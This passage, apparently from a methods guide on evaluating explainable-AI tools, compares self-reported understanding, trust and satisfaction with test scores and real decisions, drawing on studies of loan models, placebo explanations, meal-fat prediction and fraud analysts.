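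Counting false alarms again raises the number of participants needed, because some people have to judge the sound model. With 100 people for each combination of tool and model, or 400 in all, the difference in d′ between Tools A and B would fall just short of statistical significance. A study would need about 220 people per combination, or nearly 900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

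Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because someone who gets one question right is likely to get others right too. If 20 people answer ten questions each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, their 200 answers carry only as much information as about 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 71 independent ones. Hase and Bansal allowed for this by repeatedly resampling both people and questions to see how much their results varied. They collected more than 2,100 responses from 32 students, or about 200 for each combination of explanation and type of data. In their clearest result, LIME raised the share of correct predictions on tabular data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points.

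## Comparing task results with self-report and with real decisions

Ratings are much easier to collect than test scores, because researchers can ask the users of any tool whether they understood it without planting a fault or writing an answer key. If people's ratings reliably tracked their scores, researchers could skip the test. Test scores also need checking against real decisions, because a loan officer who can find a proxy when asked may not act on it when assessing applicants.

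### The usual scales

To measure an attitude, researchers usually ask people to rate several statements or questions, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and average the answers. For the invented lender's tool, they might use items like these:

| Measure | Typical item |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "The explanations were detailed enough for my needs." |
| Felt understanding | "I understand how the model reaches its decisions." |
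| Trust | "I would rely on this model to judge loan applications." |
| Confidence | "How sure are you of this answer, from 0 to 100?" |
| Workload | "How mentally demanding was the task?" |

Researchers often measure satisfaction with the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues. For workload, many use NASA's Task Load Index, on which people separately rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did.

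### Matching ratings to scores

The most common comparison is a correlation, which measures whether the people who rate their understanding highly also score well. Three invented loan officers show what it leaves out:

| | Rated understanding (1 to 5) | Rating as a percentage | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 3 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Officer B | 4 | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
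| Officer C | 5 | 100% | 70% | 30 points |

The third column puts the ratings on the same scale as the scores:

(rating − lowest possible rating) / (highest possible rating − lowest possible rating)

Ratings and scores rise together, so their correlation is 1. But each officer's rating is 30 points above their score, which shows up only in the gap between the two.

The size of the gap between self-ratings and test scores means little by itself. Nobody defined a rating of 4 as "75% correct", and an officer who chose it may have meant "well enough for my job". Harder questions would also lower the scores and widen the gap without changing what anyone knows. Researchers can still compare the gaps for two tools if everyone takes the same test.

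Asking for confidence after each question avoids some of this. If people give it as a probability, researchers can check whether the answers they are 80% sure of are right about 80% of the time. Researchers can also check whether a person is less confident in wrong answers than in right ones. An officer who is less sure when wrong will at least know when to ask a colleague.

### Better understanding, lower trust

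Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared what people understood about a biased model, what they thought they understood, whether they saw the bias, and how much they trusted the model. The model used five inputs, including sex, to recommend loans. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

The research involved 818 people recruited through Prolific, most of them with little or no knowledge of machine learning. In the main comparison, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of explanation. Everyone worked through the same seven scenarios, one of which paired a man and a woman who differed only in sex and got different recommendations. For each scenario, participants said whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most, and which inputs pushed towards yes or no. They also answered questions about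 bias and trust. These are the average total scores:

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart (stacked bars) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot (a single bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (a coloured table of contributions) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles (curves showing the effect of changing one input) | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
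| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

A company that chose its display by trust ratings would pick the profiles, one of the two displays that people understood least. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the comprehension test put the profiles at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they aren't designed to show which input matters most. The four displays at the top of the table show the size of each input's effect as a number or graphic, so their users could read several answers off the screen.

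Participants also rated how well they understood the model. The correlation between these ratings and their comprehension scores was only 0.33, slightly higher than the 0.262 in the FairAware study. One of the three questions behind the rating was how likely people would be to use the display to explain models to others, which someone could answer based on how the display looks.

Comprehension and trust were negatively correlated (−0.28). To find out why, Kaufman and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a part that goes through a third variable and a part that doesn't. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying these gives the effect through perceived bias, which is −0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. The remaining direct effect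 was close to zero (0.05) and not significant. On this reading, understanding a biased model lowers trust only because users notice the bias.

The link between perceived bias and trust may be partly due to the wording of the questions. People scored higher on perceived bias if they disagreed that the model was fair or that it used the right inputs, and higher on trust if they agreed that it was accurate and that its training data were trustworthy. Someone with a low opinion of the model overall would score high on perceived bias and low on trust. A mediation analysis also can't establish which opinion came first.

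For this reason, the researchers ran three further experiments, in which they changed one thing and measured the effects in standard deviations:

| What changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

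All three results fit the proposed path from comprehension through perceived bias to trust, but the smaller effects are less certain than the paper suggests. With about 75 people in each group, a difference of a fifth or a quarter of a standard deviation could easily be due to chance, yet the paper reports p-values below 0.001 for these differences. That could happen if the analysis treated each person's answers about the seven scenarios as independent, which would overstate the certainty. In the experiment with explicit values, the researchers also reused the earlier profile group for comparison instead of recruiting both groups together.

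Participants' beliefs about how the model would treat them mattered more to their trust than any change to the display. They trusted the model more if they thought it would give them a loan, or if they thought it would be right to refuse them one. Together, these two beliefs were associated with a difference of 1.26 standard deviations in trust.

### Trust should depend on the model

It follows that a good explanation tool should lower trust in a biased model. Researchers who treat higher trust as success will reward tools that hide the bias. They can avoid this by measuring trust in both a sound and a faulty model, as in this invented example with a scale from 1 to 7:

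| | Trust in the sound model | Trust in the faulty model | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| Tool B | 5.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Tool A has the higher average, but its users trust the faulty model almost as much as the sound one. Tool B is far more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

Kaufman and colleagues made this comparison for one display in their second experiment, and people did trust the fairer model more. Some participants still wrongly called the fairer model discriminatory because they saw sex and age among its inputs. The third experiment suggests that a designer can raise trust without improving the model. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an extreme case from Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which people trusted the same biased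 model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Satisfied with empty explanations

Satisfaction ratings have a similar problem, according to two 2025 papers by Shymanski, Brue and Sen. Both compared useful explanations with placebo explanations and with no explanation. The papers used the same design and questionnaire but separate data. One tested chess players on Mechanical Turk, and the other tested Prolific participants choosing when to claim Social Security, the US state pension.

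In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues taught two tactics through practice puzzles. After a wrong move, the software recommended the right one. The placebo group might read "This move is the most advantageous", while the group with useful explanations would read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". In the unaided test that followed, the useful explanations led to better scores than the placebos. Ratings of satisfaction and of the explanations' helpfulness did not differ significantly. But the researchers had excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. These exclusions left 70 people and probably removed many of those who had learned least.

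*Beyond Satisfaction* reports the larger and cleaner experiment, with three groups of 63 people who received useful explanations, placebo explanations or none. Participants saw a person's or couple's expected lifespan and benefits, and chose the age at which each person should start claiming. A placebo explanation might be that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The useful version would add that people with long lives should claim later to get larger monthly payments. In the test, people were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. Errors were significantly smaller after useful explanations than after placebos, but not significantly smaller than after no explanation.

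Participants were about equally satisfied with the software whether its explanations were useful or empty. The data ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale, so satisfaction ratings alone would have given no reason to choose the version with useful explanations.

Two of the three ratings were, however, related to individual performance. People who made larger errors were less satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39) and found the explanations less helpful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the software was unrelated to performance (−0.07). *Beyond Satisfaction* takes these correlations as further evidence against ratings, because the ratings were more closely related to performance than to the quality of the explanations. They could equally mean that people have some idea of how much they learned. But participants saw their errors and bonus after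 every test answer and gave their ratings afterwards, so the ratings may simply reflect those results.

These explanations taught people how to do a task, and nobody had to find a fault in a model. Users may be better or worse at judging what they have learned about a model's faults than what they have learned about a task.

### Reading more into an explanation than it says

People can also understand an explanation fully and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease. For each, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation contained the answer for only one of the statements.

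For example, a chart of overall feature importance showed how heavily a model relied on each of seven medical measurements, so it supported a statement about which one mattered most. But it didn't show whether increasing a measurement would raise or lower the predicted risk of diabetes. People should therefore have answered "cannot infer" to a statement that increasing body mass index and insulin would raise that risk.

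| Explanation | Correct on the answerable statement |
|---|---|
| Map of predictions for two inputs | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's full structure | 50% |

On the statements that the explanations couldn't settle, participants did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% were right. On average, they chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

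On the answerable statements, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. On the unanswerable ones, people who wrongly gave a definite answer tended to be more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell, significantly so for feature importance and the model's structure. Average confidence was 72 out of 100 on the answerable statements, where 64% of answers were right, and 67 on the unanswerable ones, where fewer than 39% were. If people meant these numbers as probabilities, they were slightly overconfident on the answerable statements and very overconfident on the rest. The data scientists in the duplicated-column study were similarly sure of charts that they had taken at face value.

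Ratings would not have revealed this over-reading. Participants found the map and the importance chart easiest to understand, but were more likely to over-read them than the counterfactuals. Xuan and colleagues conclude that easier explanations are more misleading. The evidence for that is thin. Only the counterfactuals differed significantly from the other explanations, and the explanation of the model's structure was both hard to understand and easy to over-read. Some participants may also have answered from general knowledge, since most people have heard that excess weight raises the risk of diabetes.

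Reading too much into an explanation is a practical danger for someone looking for proxies. If an officer took a large attribution for postcode as evidence that living in Hillside causes people to repay, they would approve the proxy because of the explanation.

Three of the researchers published a follow-up, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), in September 2026. They first interviewed nine people and found that participants often filled gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions about how it worked. Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chat assistant, did not reliably correct this. The researchers then built an assistant that detects when a user's question goes beyond the displayed chart, explains why the chart can't answer it, and offers one that can.

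The study tested the assistant with 316 new participants and two kinds of chart for a credit model: an attribution chart and a chart showing how the prediction would change as a single input varied. Participants explored two applicants, then answered ten questions about two others without the assistant's help. The chart did not contain the answers to six of the ten questions.

| Help while exploring | Unanswerable questions recognised, attribution chart | Unanswerable questions recognised, single-input chart |
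|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Assistant that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Assistant that also offered a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Part of the gain could have come from participants learning that "cannot tell" was often the right answer, as the assistant had repeatedly told them. But with the full assistant they also did better on the four questions that could be answered from the chart, by about 13 points for both kinds of chart. If they had merely chosen "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on those questions.

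The ratings barely reflected these large improvements. People did not rate the charts as significantly easier to understand with either assistant. Those whose assistant explained only the limits of the attribution chart understood it better than people who had the chart alone, but rated it as less detailed. A researcher who relied on that rating would have concluded that explaining the limits was a mistake.

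### Allowing for noisy measures

A defender of self-report could reply that short tests and questionnaires are noisy, and that noise weakens any correlation between them. Someone who understands the model may misread a question, or choose 5 today and 6 tomorrow. The reliability of a measure is the correlation researchers would expect between two equivalent versions of it, and they can use it to estimate the correlation without noise:

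corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

Suppose the reliabilities in Kaufman and colleagues' study were 0.7 and 0.6. The observed 0.33 would then imply

0.33 / √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.33 / 0.65 ≈ 0.51

The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so this correction raises the share from 11% to 26%. With that much in common, it would be too strong to conclude that people have no idea what they understand. But about three-quarters of the variation in actual understanding would still be unrelated to felt understanding. Noise could be hiding a perfect correlation only if both reliabilities were about 0.33, which would make the measures nearly useless.

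The correction also doesn't make the ratings more useful in practice. A lender that asks its officers how well they understood a tool gets the noisy answers, which have a correlation of 0.33 with test scores.

### What researchers still need ratings for

Only users can say what a tool is like to use. A tool may produce excellent scores in a paid study and then go unused because people find it exhausting. Participants can also point out fixable problems that can't be identified from a low score alone. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, for instance, some participants found it confusing that SHAP charts use red for positive contributions and blue for negative ones.

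Researchers also need trust ratings to check that trust falls when a model is faulty, and confidence ratings to find mistakes that people won't think to question. Ratings can show whether people consider a known difference in treatment fair. In all these cases, ratings supplement the test results but can't replace them.

### Whether test scores predict decisions

Buçinca and colleagues examined whether test results carry over to decisions, although their test was a simulation task rather than a detection task. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 meal photos and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time.

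In the simulation experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content of meals themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation. The explanations were either four photos of meals that the AI identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

| | Simulation, similar meals | Simulation, ingredients | Decision, similar meals | Decision, ingredients |
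|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI or its explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted explanations that showed similar meals when predicting the AI's answer, but preferred and trusted those that showed ingredients when making their own decisions. In the decision experiment, when the AI was wrong, people more often gave the right answer if they saw similar meals, even though they trusted that explanation less. Their scores at predicting the AI's answer didn't predict this advantage, because they were the same for both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

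They suggest that the difference comes from attention. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, their preferences resembled those in the simulation experiment, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations too.

The same could apply to detection tasks. Asking officers to find a proxy makes them search the chart for one, which they may never do at work. A detection score is therefore better evidence that people can find a fault when asked to look than that they will notice one unprompted. The score is still useful, because people who miss a fault while searching for it are unlikely to notice it while thinking about something else.

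Explanations helped overall in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with recommendations and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Studies with professionals have been less encouraging.

### Fraud analysts at work

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, describes a test designed to be as close to real work as possible. Three professional analysts reviewed past purchases from a large online shop and could approve each one, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers tested seven displays, including two kinds of placebo, with 500 purchases each. One placebo highlighted random inputs, and the other highlighted irrelevant details such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

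The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Mistakes on expensive purchases counted for more, and approving a fraudulent purchase counted as more costly than blocking a legitimate one.

| Display | Revenue lost | Correct decisions | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
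| Details and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| The same, with SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| The same, with random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| The same, with irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

The risk score made the analysts much faster. None of the explanations led to significantly better decisions than the score alone, and two of the three slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. Yet the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often when they had explanations.

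The analysts' confidence fell back with the random and irrelevant inputs, so they could tell real explanations from fake ones. Unlike the satisfaction ratings in the Social Security experiment, their confidence ratings depended on the explanations' content. But higher confidence didn't indicate better decisions, because the analysts did about as well with the fake explanations.

The choice of outcome measure mattered too. Analysts using LIME made the most correct decisions but also had the largest losses, although neither difference was significant. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so someone who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any of the displays. An earlier experiment with the same three analysts used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest purchases, measured accuracy, and concluded that explanations helped.

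With only three analysts, the researchers had to introduce the displays one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last. By the time the analysts saw the placebos, they may have learned to ignore whatever didn't help, which could explain part of the difference in speed.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger group. Its 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets. The study compared showing no explanation with showing explanations from eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in the inputs that the calculation hasn't yet revealed. Some of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company whose staff also took part in the earlier study, so the two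 results aren't fully independent.

No version significantly improved accuracy, but with three of them, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about one and a half times those without explanations. The version people found clearest was not among those three.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Their results don't show that, because accuracy did not fall and people can become more confident without following more wrong predictions. The study could also have missed modest effects on accuracy. For the version that raised confidence most, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44 times the odds of a correct decision, so someone who is right 75% of the time without help could be right anywhere from 67% to 81% of the time with it.

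Both fraud studies concern decisions about single cases, not the decision to deploy a model. An explanation that doesn't help an analyst judge one purchase could still help a risk officer discover that the model relies on a proxy. The officer could then have the model fixed for every later case, though neither study tested this.

### Acting on a fault once it is visible

Even people who notice a fault may not respond to it well. Goyal and colleagues' participants noticed the gender bias in a loan model and still followed its advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found a different problem when participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies, using an AI's recommendation and highlights showing which words it was based on.

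When the explanations highlighted words about gender, people thought the AI was less fair and overrode it more often, which countered recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people went along with the AI even where this reinforced stereotyped errors. The gendered words made people distrust the AI in general, but neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

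An officer who learned that postcode was a proxy could make the same mistake. Suppose the lender's model refuses 100 applicants from outside Hillside, of whom 40 would have repaid. If the officer overrode every refusal, those 40 would get loans, but so would the 60 who would default. The officer would have found the fault and acted on it, but made 60 wrong decisions instead of the model's 40. To detect this, researchers have to count overrides of correct and incorrect recommendations separately.
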